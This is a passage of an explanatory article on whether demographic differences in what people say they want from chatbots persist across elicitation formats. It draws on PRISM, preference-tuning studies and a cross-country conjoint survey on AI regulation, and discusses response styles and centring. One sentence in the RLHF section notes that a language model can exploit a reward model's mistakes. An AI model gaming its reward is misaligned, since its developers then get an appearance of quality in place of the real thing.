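# Whether demographic differences in stated preferences survive a change in how preferences are elicited

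## Preference data, demographic groups and three ways of asking

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting text. To make it helpful and safe, developers also collect preference data, which consist of ratings, comparisons and comments in which people say what they want from the model or judge its output. The average answers of women and men, of older and younger people, or of different ethnic groups often differ, and these differences have become part of an argument about whose preferences a model should learn.

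However, each difference comes from asking a particular question. Researchers may ask people how important safety is to them, how safe a certain response was, or which of two responses they prefer. An *elicitation format* is the way of asking for a preference, and a *group gap* is the difference between two demographic groups in the average of a preference measure. The elicitation format can affect the size of a group gap, and sometimes whether there is a gap at all. Anyone who wants to train a model differently because of a gap therefore needs to know whether it would still appear under another format.

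### From human judgements to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains to statisticians how developers usually train language models on human preferences. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on good answers that people have written. People then compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal response, especially when tone or creativity matters. The developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which predicts which responses people prefer by giving each one a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point, because the language model can otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. This procedure is called reinforcement learning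 from human feedback. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons that one response beats another, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

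Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, the dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political offices change hands, and the participant preferred this second response. That pair is one item of training data. We would expect little difference between demographic groups on it, but more on a question about abortion or immigration.

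The formula does not use general statements such as "safety matters a great deal to me". Developers can instead write such statements down as principles and train the model to follow them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that users can also enter them on a chatbot's settings pages, where there is space to describe what they like. The two kinds of data are therefore used differently, and a gap in one need not affect the other.

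### Whose feedback, and with what weight

Developers commonly fit a single reward model to all raters' comparisons. Suppose younger raters prefer response A to response B in 70% of cases, older raters do so in 30%, and younger raters supply 80% of the comparisons. The pooled rate is then 62%, so the reward model scores A higher and the trained system tends to favour A for everyone, including older users. If the two groups had supplied equal numbers of comparisons, the pooled rate would have been 50% and the reward model would have scored A and B equally.

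Early preference data came from small groups of raters. According to Kirk and colleagues, 28 raters, all living in the United States, gave more than 80% of the feedback for an assistant that Bai and colleagues described in 2022. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had 40 raters. Of the 19 who answered questions about themselves, none was 65 or older.

Kirk and colleagues also used their data to examine how relying on a narrow pool of participants might affect a wider population. They let random draws of participants pick a favourite among 21 models, imposed that model on the wider population and measured how much the wider population liked it. When only American men picked, Americans as a whole tended to get a model they liked less than when a representative draw picked. When only white Americans picked, the average for the population was higher, but non-white participants were worse off.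 Even the most popular model was the top choice less than half the time when shown with three others selected at random.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, went further by training models on each group's answers. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, using five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are presumably changes in odds, not scale points. When Ali and colleagues tuned seven language models on women's ratings, the models produced text that scored 0.035 lower on their toxicity measure than when the same models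 were tuned on men's ratings. This difference is real but small compared with the 0.242 reduction from tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings.

The rule for combining disagreeing raters made more difference than the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by the 0.242 just mentioned when the researchers kept every rating, and by 0.158 when they replaced the ratings of each response with a majority vote. Tuning on five categories also worked better than tuning on two (0.242 against 0.198). This last comparison shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, but it does not test elicitation formats, because the participants answered only once, on a five-point scale, and the researchers collapsed their answers afterwards. The participants were never asked a yes-or-no question, so how they would have answered one is unknown.

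### Three ways of asking

Three formats matter most below. In a *stated rating*, a person rates how important an attribute of AI behaviour is to them in general, without being shown a response. In a *performance judgement*, they rate how well a particular response did on an attribute, such as safety or factuality. The ratings Ali and colleagues collected are performance judgements. In a *forced choice*, the person must pick one of two or more options and cannot rate them equally.

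Suppose women, on average, give safety a higher stated rating than men do. They may also choose safer responses, but there are at least three reasons they might not. The responses on offer may be about equally safe, which leaves no basis for choosing between them on safety. The women may rate every attribute higher, which would reflect how they use the scale rather than what they prioritise (a *response style*, in the language of survey research). Or safety may matter to them a good deal, but less than getting a usable answer, so they choose the usable answer whenever the two conflict. Conversely, two groups may attach the same importance to safety but disagree about whether a given reply on, say, mixing medicines is safe. Their stated ratings would then match while their performance judgements differed.

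Chen and colleagues take a more general reason for doubt from the psychology of judgement. Readers cannot see a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues such as length, layout and a confident tone. In a stated rating, people name the quality, whereas in a choice they respond to the cues, and they can only partly report which cues influenced them. There is also evidence that people often form preferences when asked, and that the result depends on the task. If so, some gaps between groups will be specific to the format used and have no single true size that a better question would reveal.

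What people mention does seem to vary with the question. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares how often certain themes occur in two sets of written comments. In PRISM's survey, where people described how an AI should behave in general, 10.7% of the records contained a word related to safety and 25.5% a word related to tone. In HelpSteer 2, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences between specific responses, the shares were 2.5% and 3.6%. Different people wrote the two sets, about different material, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the question. The difference is still large and in the expected direction, since someone comparing two answers about spreadsheets has little reason to think about harm.

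*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports on people who chose between an original response and a version edited to reduce harm. They preferred the edited version 66.8% of the time, and the study found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience. Ali and colleagues did find gaps between groups in ratings, but this contrast doesn't show that gaps disappear when people have to choose. The two studies differ in their participants, their responses and the groups they compare, and a non-significant result does not establish that groups agree. Testing the effect of format requires asking the same people about the same attributes in more than one way.

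### The design of PRISM

PRISM comes close to that. Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, between 22 November and 22 December 2023. A survey was completed by 1,500 people, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants were born in 75 countries. The core of the sample is two groups of about 300 people, one in the United Kingdom and one in the United States. The researchers matched these groups to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants.

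The PRISM sample is broad for the field but uneven. Its 757 men and 718 women are enough for a fair comparison, but it has 969 white participants against 122 Black and 95 Asian ones. Only 50 participants were born in the Middle East, nearly all of them in Israel. A difference between regions in PRISM may therefore reflect only one or two countries, and the participants are English speakers who do online tasks for money.

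Participants first completed a survey about themselves and their experience with chatbots. In it, they also rated eight attributes by moving a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree": whether an AI's responses reflect their values, whether they are creative, well written, factual, safe and helpful, whether they cover several viewpoints, and whether the AI adapts to the user. The software stored each slider position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it. Participants gave these stated ratings before seeing a response from any model in the study.

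Participants then held conversations, ideally six: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on a controversial subject. They wrote an opening message, and up to four different models replied. They rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with only the highest-scoring model, and ties were broken at random. At every later turn, participants rated two replies from that model.

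When the conversation was over, participants went back to the top-rated reply from the opening turn. They gave performance judgements on seven of the eight attributes (Kirk and colleagues dropped the one about adapting to the user, since the models did not do so). Then they rated how much each of the seven had mattered in choosing that reply over the others. A rating of this last sort is a *choice reason*. For either set they could mark an attribute as not applicable. The item on safety appeared in three wordings:

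| Format | Start of the item | Rest of the item | Ends of the slider | Mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | "It is important that an AI language model…" | "produces responses that are safe and do not risk harm to myself and others" | strongly disagree / strongly agree | 80.2 (25.2) |
| Performance judgement | "This response…" | "was safe and doesn't risk harm to myself and others" | performed very poorly / performed very well | 85.1 (19.3) |
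| Choice reason | "I chose this response because it…" | "was safe and doesn't risk harm to myself and others" | very unimportant / very important | 72.1 (27.8) |

The averages for the whole sample, before any division into groups, already shift by 13 points between ways of asking. Safety has the highest mean of the seven attributes when people judge performance but ranks fourth as a reason for choosing, probably because most replies were safe and so safety seldom distinguished them. In the slightly smaller sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, factuality falls from 88.7 as a stated rating to 79.4 as a choice reason, while reflecting one's values rises from 54.2 to 67.0. Part of that rise may come from the option to skip. In conversations on a free topic, participants marked the values item as not applicable 21% of the time, and those who answered it presumably had a conversation in which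 values were relevant.

### Reasons are not choices

The choice reasons in PRISM, labelled "choice attributes" in its data files, are self-reports about a choice, given after the whole conversation was over. Despite the label, they are not forced choices, because a participant could rate all seven attributes 100 without ranking safety against factuality. In the case of a tie, the participant gave reasons for a choice the software had made at random. A group gap in choice reasons shows that one group more strongly *reports* having been moved by, for instance, safety, but not whether its members in fact picked safer replies.

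Participants' preferences between two replies have to be inferred from the scores they gave. Suppose a participant scored four opening replies at 82, 80, 41 and 12. Four replies make six pairs, and treating the higher-scored reply in each pair as the preferred one gives six comparisons of the sort used to train a reward model. But the two-point gap between 82 and 80 may only reflect imprecise hand movement on an unnumbered slider. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models, they treated scores within five points as ties, which would leave this participant with five comparisons. A different threshold could change which pairs count as ties.

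Choices derived in this way differ from forced ones because participants could score two replies equally and were never asked to break the tie. Kirk and colleagues used a slider because it captures how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, and because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that it might have been wiser to make participants rank the replies, or to collect both ratings and rankings. PRISM contains no forced choices. The derived choices are also between whole replies, so they show which reply someone preferred but not why. To conclude that safety was the cause, an analyst must measure how safe each reply was, or how safe other people found the model behind it.

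PRISM also collected free-text answers before the conversations, in which participants described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses these answers, which average 40 words, and treats them as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what people had recently read or used. Free-text answers include wishes that lists of attributes leave out. But they are hard to use as evidence of differences between groups, because a person who doesn't mention safety may still care about it and have thought of something else first.

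Participants in PRISM talked to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and small open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all instructed to keep replies to 50 words. Newer models had already overtaken several of these by the time Kirk and colleagues published, so the dataset can't show which model people would prefer today. The models' age also affects the gaps between groups, though unevenly. The best and worst replies in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, and most people of any background will reject a plainly poor reply. Models closer in quality might leave more room for taste, and so for groups to differ. The stated ratings don't depend on any particular model, but they also date from 2023, when one in ten participants was not familiar with language models at all. Researchers still return to the data in 2026 because of its design, in which one person answers about the same attributes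 in several formats.

### What can happen to a gap when the format changes

Suppose that women in such a dataset rate the importance of safety five points higher than men do. This invented gap would be a fifth of the standard deviation in the table. An analyst then measures the gap between the same women and men in another format. Points of importance, points of performance and percentages of choices are not directly comparable, so the analyst converts both gaps to a common unit, such as standard deviations. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

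- **The gap persists.** Women also favour the safer reply more than men do, by a similar margin. The difference is then unlikely to be a product of one way of asking, and the case for taking it into account in training is at its best.
- **The gap shrinks.** It keeps its direction and loses size. Some of the original five points may have come from the use of the scale, or safety may have yielded to other attributes when actual replies were at hand.
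- **The gap vanishes.** Women and men choose alike. To conclude this, the analyst needs an estimate precise enough to rule out a gap worth caring about; an estimate near zero with a wide margin of error leaves the matter open.
- **The gap reverses.** Women state that safety matters more and pick the safer reply less often than men.

A reversal can occur without anyone being inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals (such as "Sorry, I cannot engage") lowered a reply's score. Suppose the safest reply is often a refusal, and the women in the sample tend to ask questions that provoke one. They could then value safety more than the men do and still reject the safest reply more often, because it didn't help with their questions.

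## Stated ratings: separating a preference from a way of using the scale

A PRISM participant's slider rating of an attribute depends on how much the attribute matters to her, but also on how readily she agrees with statements of any kind and how strong a feeling must be before she calls it strong. If two demographic groups differ in these last two habits, their average ratings can differ even when their preferences are the same.

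### Habits that move a rating

*Agreement bias*, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is a tendency to choose the agreeing side of a scale whatever the statement. One explanation, given in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, is that people understand a statement by first accepting it, and only then consider whether to reject it. The second step takes effort, so tired or uninterested people may skip it. An analyst can't detect this bias from PRISM's stated ratings alone, because all eight items describe a good quality as important, and a participant who agrees with everything gives eight high ratings. If a few items had described a quality as unimportant, she would have contradicted herself, and the analyst could have noticed.

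*Extreme responding* is a tendency to use the ends of the scale, while some people instead stay near the middle. Kirk and colleagues found signs of both in participants' scores for replies, which were given on the same kind of slider. The scores clustered at 1, at 100 and at 50, the slider's starting position.

*Socially desirable answering* means giving the answer that makes a good impression. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* mentions it as a well-established pattern among East Asian respondents, who may want to keep relations harmonious. Some attributes probably invite it more than others. Few people would want to tell a researcher that they don't mind an AI harming others, but nobody looks bad for being indifferent to creativity. Kirk and colleagues consider a similar explanation for why stated ratings correlate so weakly with participants' later feedback.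 A person may say that she cares about safety because a researcher is asking, and then attend to other things in the conversation.

The *reference-group effect* occurs when people rate themselves against their own community instead of a common standard. In *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures*, Japanese participants rated themselves less agreeable and less conscientious than German participants did, perhaps because they compared themselves with neighbours who set a high standard. Similarly, a fairly cautious person surrounded by very cautious people may conclude that safety isn't especially important to her. The effect is probably weaker for PRISM's items, which ask what an AI should do, than for questions about one's own character. Where it occurs, it tends to hide real differences between groups.

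### Intercepts and slopes

A simple equation separates the preference from the habit:

observed rating = a_g + b_g × θ + error

Here θ (theta) is a person's underlying preference, which nobody can observe directly, and g stands for her group. The intercept a_g is the average rating that members of the group give when their preference is neutral (θ = 0). The slope b_g is the number of points their rating rises for each extra unit of preference. The error covers whatever is left, such as a slip of the hand, and averages out over many people. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean preferences of groups A and B, the gap in their average ratings is therefore

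gap = (a_B − a_A) + (b_B × μ_B − b_A × μ_A)

When the two groups have the same mean preference μ, the gap becomes (a_B − a_A) + (b_B − b_A) × μ. This is guaranteed to be zero for every attribute only if the groups have equal intercepts and equal slopes. Survey researchers call that condition *measurement invariance* and have formal tests for it. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* treats it as a prerequisite for comparing groups. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of preference and habit combined more precise.

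Suppose group A follows the rule 50 + 10θ and group B follows 60 + 10θ. Only the intercepts differ, so B rates every attribute 10 points higher than A at the same level of preference. Agreement bias, also called acquiescence, produces this pattern. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values and gender roles across Europe, describes how this bias inflates intercepts and shifts one country's scores relative to another's.

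Suppose B follows 50 + 15θ instead, so that only the slopes differ. If both groups put factuality at 2, creativity at 0 and reflecting their own values at −1, then A's ratings are 70, 50 and 40, while B's are 80, 50 and 35. B appears to care more about factuality, equally about creativity and less about values, although the two groups agree on all three. Extreme responding has roughly this effect, which is harder to recognise than a uniform shift because it looks like a difference in priorities. These unequal slopes can also hide a real difference. If A puts factuality at 3 and B puts it at 2, both groups rate it 80.

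The equation also describes the reference-group effect. If people report only how far their preference is above or below their own group's average, the intercept falls as that average rises, and every group has the same mean rating.

*Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) shows that a tendency to choose the ends of a scale can affect a study's findings. It reanalysed a study of 45 countries that had related people's ratings of love in their relationships to their country's human development index, which combines income, health and education. In the original study, reported love rose with development up to a point and then fell. The reanalysis compared a model that ignored extreme responding with one that let it vary by country. The coefficient for the curve was −0.06 (95% interval −0.10 to −0.02) in the first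 model and −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01) in the second. The second interval includes zero, so the curve is no longer clearly established, but it also includes the first estimate, so the reanalysis doesn't refute the original finding.

### Centring each person's ratings

A finer scale does not solve the problem. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) reports that moving from five points to seven reduced the use of both the ends and the middle, but did little to reduce differences between countries in how readily people agree or disagree. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, a review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, cites evidence that a habit of choosing the midpoint appears once a scale has nine or more categories, and PRISM's slider has about a hundred positions. Analysts therefore usually try to remove the effects of these habits from the data afterwards.

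The simplest correction is *within-person centring*, in which the analyst subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose group A rates factuality 80, safety 75, creativity 60 and values 45, and group B rates each of them 10 points higher, at 90, 85, 70 and 55. In a large sample, all four gaps would be statistically significant, yet both groups put the attributes in the same order and the same distance apart. Group A's average is 65 and group B's is 75, so after centring both groups have +15, +10, −5 and −20, and the gaps disappear.

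But centring can also create false differences. Suppose instead that the groups use the scale in the same way and differ only on safety, which B rates 12 points higher. B's average over the four attributes is then 12 / 4 = 3 points higher. Subtracting the averages leaves a gap of +9 on safety and creates a gap of −3 on each of the other attributes. A researcher who looked only at the centred data could wrongly report that group B cares less about factuality, creativity and values.

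| What differs between B and A | Raw gaps (safety, factuality, creativity, values) | Gaps after centring |
|---|---|---|
| B rates everything 10 higher | +10, +10, +10, +10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B rates safety alone 12 higher | +12, 0, 0, 0 | +9, −3, −3, −3 |
| B rates everything except safety 12 lower | 0, −12, −12, −12 | +9, −3, −3, −3 |

The last two rows have very different raw ratings but are identical after centring. Centred gaps must sum to zero, so they show which attributes a group ranks relatively higher, but not whether it wants more of one thing or less of the others. The distortion shrinks as the number of attributes grows. With k attributes and a true gap of d on one of them, centring leaves d − d/k on that attribute and −d/k on each of the rest. With the seven attributes that appear throughout PRISM, a true gap of 12 would become 10.3, and each of the other six attributes would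 show a gap of −1.7.

Centring also works only against a habit that affects all attributes equally. If one group is more anxious to make a good impression, and this raises its rating of safety but not of creativity, the gap on safety will remain after centring, slightly reduced, and look like a genuine priority. Subtracting an average also doesn't remove a difference in slopes. Chen and colleagues deal with this by also dividing each person's centred ratings by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who uses the whole slider and someone who uses a narrow stretch have comparable profiles. But a participant who rates four attributes 88, 89, 90 and 91 then gets the same profile as one who rates them 20, 40, 60 and 80, although one-point differences may mean nothing on an unnumbered slider.

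In principle, researchers could measure each person's habit of using the scale separately, from many unrelated statements or from pairs that contradict each other, and then subtract it. A gap on safety would then not be spread over the other attributes. However, PRISM's list of attributes does not include the questions this requires, and the method may not work. *Modeling Wording Effects* concludes that a statistical model of such habits did not help recover people's uncontaminated scores.

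Kirk and colleagues found two clusters of correlated attributes in PRISM's stated ratings. People who gave high ratings to factuality also tended to give them to fluency and helpfulness, while values, creativity and adaptation to the user formed the other cluster. If agreement bias were the main influence, people who rated one attribute highly would rate them all highly, and we would expect one cluster. So participants were responding to the content, though a general rating habit could still have had a smaller effect. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a consumer survey in which concern for one's health correlated with ethnocentrism at 0.28, for no obvious reason. The correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles. The more plausible correlation between concern for health and concern for quality fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

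### Ratings near the top of the scale

The equation has no upper limit, but the slider stops at 100. When many people's ratings are already near 100, a stronger preference or a greater readiness to agree cannot raise them much. This *ceiling effect* matters far more for some of PRISM's attributes than for others. In the sample that Chen and colleagues analysed, the stated importance of helpfulness has a mean of 89.6 (standard deviation 14.3), while that of reflecting the user's values has a mean of 54.2 (standard deviation 26.3). The average rating could therefore rise by 46 points for values but by only 10 for helpfulness. Fluency (mean 86.8) and factuality are nearly as close to the limit.

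The gap between groups on helpfulness will therefore tend to be smaller than the gap on values, even if the groups differ equally in their preferences for both. Two groups may rate helpfulness almost identically only because many of their ratings are near the top of the scale. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation helps a little, because the ceiling compresses the spread too, but it can't recover differences among people who all marked 100.

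Centring also works less well when ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose the group that rates everything 10 points higher is rating four attributes, but its average for helpfulness can rise by only 4 points because too many people reach the maximum. The raw gaps are then 10, 10, 10 and 4. Their mean is 8.5, so centring leaves +1.5 on three attributes and −4.5 on helpfulness. The group appears to care less about helpfulness than others do, when it is only more inclined to agree.

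Safety falls in between. Its ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is larger than the roughly 20 points between their mean and the top of the scale. That is possible only if many participants rate safety near 100 and a minority rate it far lower. A gap between women and men could arise because most women rate safety slightly higher, or because a small number of men rate it very low. A developer might respond differently to each, so the whole distributions are worth comparing as well as the means.

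### Seven countries on governing AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked the same people for both ratings and choices, which lets us see how differences in scale use affect comparisons between groups. They asked about regulation, not chatbot replies. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

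Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each proposal, software randomly combined an objective (people's safety or technological innovation), a responsible party (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features are combined at random, the difference between how often respondents choose safety proposals and how often they choose innovation proposals estimates the effect of the objective itself.

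Across all seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so it couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, respondents therefore chose safety roughly 61% of the time. Aiming at safety raised ratings by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. Government authority and international rules each raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 3 percentage points and its rating by less than 0.1 points, so the objective mattered most in both formats.

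The table gives the effect of safety on choices in each country. It also gives each country's average answer to a question, asked before the experiment, about whether AI requires regulation. That question resembles PRISM's stated ratings more closely than the choices do, because respondents agreed or disagreed with a general statement.

| Country | Effect of safety on choice (percentage points) | "AI requires regulation": mean (1–7) | Standard deviation |
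|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.54 | 1.47 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.30 | 1.44 |
| United States | 16.8 | 5.40 | 1.59 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 5.07 | 1.89 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 5.28 | 1.66 |
| India | 3.0 | 4.77 | 1.97 |
| China | 1.3 | 5.59 | 1.00 |

Chinese respondents rated all the proposals in the experiment higher than respondents elsewhere did. Anyone who compared the average ratings of safety-oriented proposals alone could conclude that Chinese people want such regulation the most. But they rated the innovation-oriented proposals higher too. When Lundgren and Tallberg instead took the difference between the two kinds of proposal within each country, the ranking of countries closely resembled the ranking by choices, in which China comes last. (The effects for China and India fell just short of statistical significance, though both reached it when the researchers left out the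 survey weights.)

The ranking held up because, in the equation, a country's intercept is part of both its safety rating and its innovation rating, so subtracting one from the other removes it, as within-person centring does. Subtraction would not remove a difference in slopes, but the choices involved no scale and gave a similar ranking, so the countries' slopes probably don't differ enough to change the order. The agreement between choices and ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from two separate surveys, because respondents rated each pair immediately after choosing between its members, and many would have wanted their ratings to match their choice.

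Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the high Chinese ratings to response style, but they did not test this, and earlier research doesn't clearly predict it. In a study of 26 countries, Harzing found that respondents in China and Hong Kong had a medium tendency to agree, seldom disagreed, avoided both ends of the scale and often chose the middle. *Measuring feasibility* cites a finding that Japanese and Chinese immigrants to the United States chose neutral ratings more often than Americans did, and positive ones less often. Seldom disagreeing would raise an average rating, but often choosing the middle would usually lower one that is already positive. Chinese respondents may also really have favoured regulation of every kind. The comparison of safety with innovation doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

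It does matter for the general question about regulation, where there is nothing to subtract. China has the highest mean, just ahead of the United Kingdom, and by far the smallest standard deviation. But after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds and attitudes, Lundgren and Tallberg estimated that Chinese support was 0.30 points lower than British support. When they repeated the analysis with a simpler outcome, whether a person answered 5 or more, Chinese respondents were more likely to agree than comparable British ones, although this result is borderline. The two results can both be true if Chinese answers cluster at "somewhat agree" and "agree" while British answers spread out to "strongly agree" and to disagreement. Which of the two countries supports regulation more therefore depends on how the answers are summarised.

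### Which groups have which habits

Researchers could correct for how each demographic group uses a scale if they knew exactly how each group used it, but the review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas shows that they are far from knowing this.

| Comparison | Agreement bias | Extreme responding |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated with more educated people | Stronger in most studies | Stronger in most studies; no difference in some |
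| Older with younger people | Stronger in several studies; no difference in one | Stronger, weaker or no different; in one study, stronger among both the young and the old |
| Women with men | Stronger in some studies; no difference in others | Stronger, weaker or no different |
| People on lower with people on higher incomes | Generally stronger | Generally stronger |
| African Americans and Hispanics with white Americans | Stronger in some studies | Stronger in some studies; another found no general pattern among minorities |

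Some of these contradictions may come from the measures themselves. *Using ad hoc measures for response styles* (De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten, 2010) urges caution about improvised measures of agreement bias and extreme responding, and says the choice of measure is crucial for judging studies that link these habits to age, education or national culture. The mixed results for age may also have a simpler cause in the ages each study sampled. If the young and the old both favour the ends of the scale, a study with few young people will find that extreme responding increases with age, and one with few old people will find that it decreases.

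Where the evidence on response habits is consistent, it can help identify which gaps to distrust. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people aged 65 and over rated the need for regulation 0.60 points higher than people under 35, other things being equal. Older people tend to agree more readily with statements, so part of this gap could be habit. Highly educated people rated the need 0.66 points higher than people with little education. Because less educated people tend to agree more readily, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

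The evidence on gender is too mixed to predict even the direction of a difference in scale use, but such a difference can still produce a false gap between women and men. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that studies had repeatedly found a gender difference in passive leadership, a style in which a manager avoids making decisions. A later study showed that women used the highest and lowest answers more than men did. After adjusting for this, it found that the relationship between gender and leadership style was spurious. Anyone comparing women and men in PRISM would have to examine how they used this particular slider, because the existing evidence doesn't support a standard correction.

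*Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that researchers can also mistake the response styles of American minorities for real ethnic differences. Some people may find rating scales themselves awkward. *Measuring feasibility* cites studies in which Southeast Asian and Salvadoran respondents preferred to answer yes or no, and Mexican immigrants had trouble telling the points of a scale apart.

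Differences between countries can be large. In Harzing's study, respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japanese respondents agreed the least of all 26 nationalities and chose the middle of the scale the most. Respondents in Malaysia and India showed the reverse of the Chinese pattern on nearly every measure. A category such as "Asian" can therefore group together people who use the scale in opposite ways. Harzing found differences even within Malaysia, where ethnic Chinese respondents fell between Malays and respondents from mainland China and Hong Kong.

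People who answer in a second language also tend to agree less, avoid the ends of the scale and use the middle more. PRISM's participants all answered in English, so language could explain part of any difference between those born in Mexico and those born in the United States. Harzing also found that countries looked more alike when people answered in English rather than in their own languages, but the effect was very small and was significant in only a quarter of the comparisons.

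### Whether a response style carries meaning

Response styles, which we have so far treated as contamination, may instead be part of the person. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that agreement bias, extreme responding and related habits were largely stable over a year, and that agreement bias persisted over four years in another study. Harzing found more agreement and more positive extreme answers in countries with greater collectivism, extraversion and acceptance of unequal power. If the readiness to agree reflects a culture that values harmony, removing it may remove part of what distinguishes the groups.

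Most of the evidence that ties these habits to personality comes from questionnaires with rating scales. A person who likes the ends of the scale will use them when describing her character too, so the two measures will correlate for that reason alone. *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, avoids this problem by taking its personality data from a forced-choice questionnaire, which response styles should affect less. It compares these data with measures of agreement bias, extreme responding and midpoint responding from six waves of an international social survey, and with a separate measure of socially desirable answering.

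A response style may reveal something about a person without revealing anything about what she wants from an AI. Someone who agrees with statements about factuality, family life and train fares alike may be courteous or deferential. A developer who took her high rating of safety as a sign of special concern would misunderstand her.

The objection has more force when the habit appears only in answers about AI. A group might rate every attribute highly because its members have had bad experiences with chatbots and want all of the attributes improved. Centring would remove that demand along with any agreement bias, and dividing by the standard deviation would remove the difference between people who feel strongly about their priorities and people who barely have any. The choice between raw and adjusted ratings therefore depends on the decision they will inform. A developer who has to trade safety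 against creativity needs relative priorities, so centred ratings are suitable. Only raw ratings can show whether a group expects more from AI overall, and only if the groups use the scale in the same way.

Analysts can report both raw importance and relative profiles, as Chen and colleagues do. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible corrections to see how much the conclusion changes, since it isn't clear which one is best for a given dataset. Neither raw ratings nor relative profiles are enough alone, as the 33 participants in Chen and colleagues' sample who gave all seven attributes the same rating show. These participants had no relative priorities to analyse, so the researchers had to exclude them from the analyses of relative profiles. Some may have been rushing through the survey, while others may have thought that all seven attributes mattered equally.

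## Performance judgements: what a rating of an actual response adds and confounds

A stated rating doesn't show what the person had in mind. Someone who rates the importance of safety at 95 may be thinking of bomb-making instructions, bad medical advice or swearing. A performance judgement is about a particular response, so researchers can read what the person was judging and, if several people judged the same response, see where they disagree. But the judgement depends on the response as well as the person, and members of different groups may have seen different responses.

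### Quality, perception and standards

A performance judgement has at least three ingredients:

judgement = quality + perception − standard + error

*Quality* is the average judgement all raters would give the response. *Perception* is how much better or worse the response looks to this rater than to others. For example, a nurse may spot a dangerous dose that most people would miss. The *standard* is how much more the rater demands than others do before calling a response good. Habits such as agreement bias and extreme responding also affect the answer but are not in the equation.

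The gap between two groups therefore has three parts:

gap = difference in quality + difference in perception − difference in standard

The importance of the attribute can influence these but is separate from them. Suppose safety matters more to women than to men. Women may then hold replies to a higher standard, which lowers their safety judgements. They may also pick safer replies when they have a choice, which raises their judgements if, as in PRISM, people judge only the replies they picked. Women's average judgement could be lower or higher than men's, depending on which effect is larger, or the same if the effects are equal. A gap in stated importance therefore doesn't predict even the direction of the gap in performance judgements.

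### Four confounds in PRISM's judgements

PRISM participants wrote their own opening messages, so two groups could get different replies from the same model. If older participants asked about their medicines and younger ones about recipes, the replies to the older group would carry more risk. Older participants might then rate safety lower only because of what they asked. PRISM's three types of conversation only partly limit this problem, because people could still choose different subjects within each type.

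The surest remedy is to have members of every group rate the same items. Analysts can then fit a model of this form:

rating = group effect + rater effect + item effect + error

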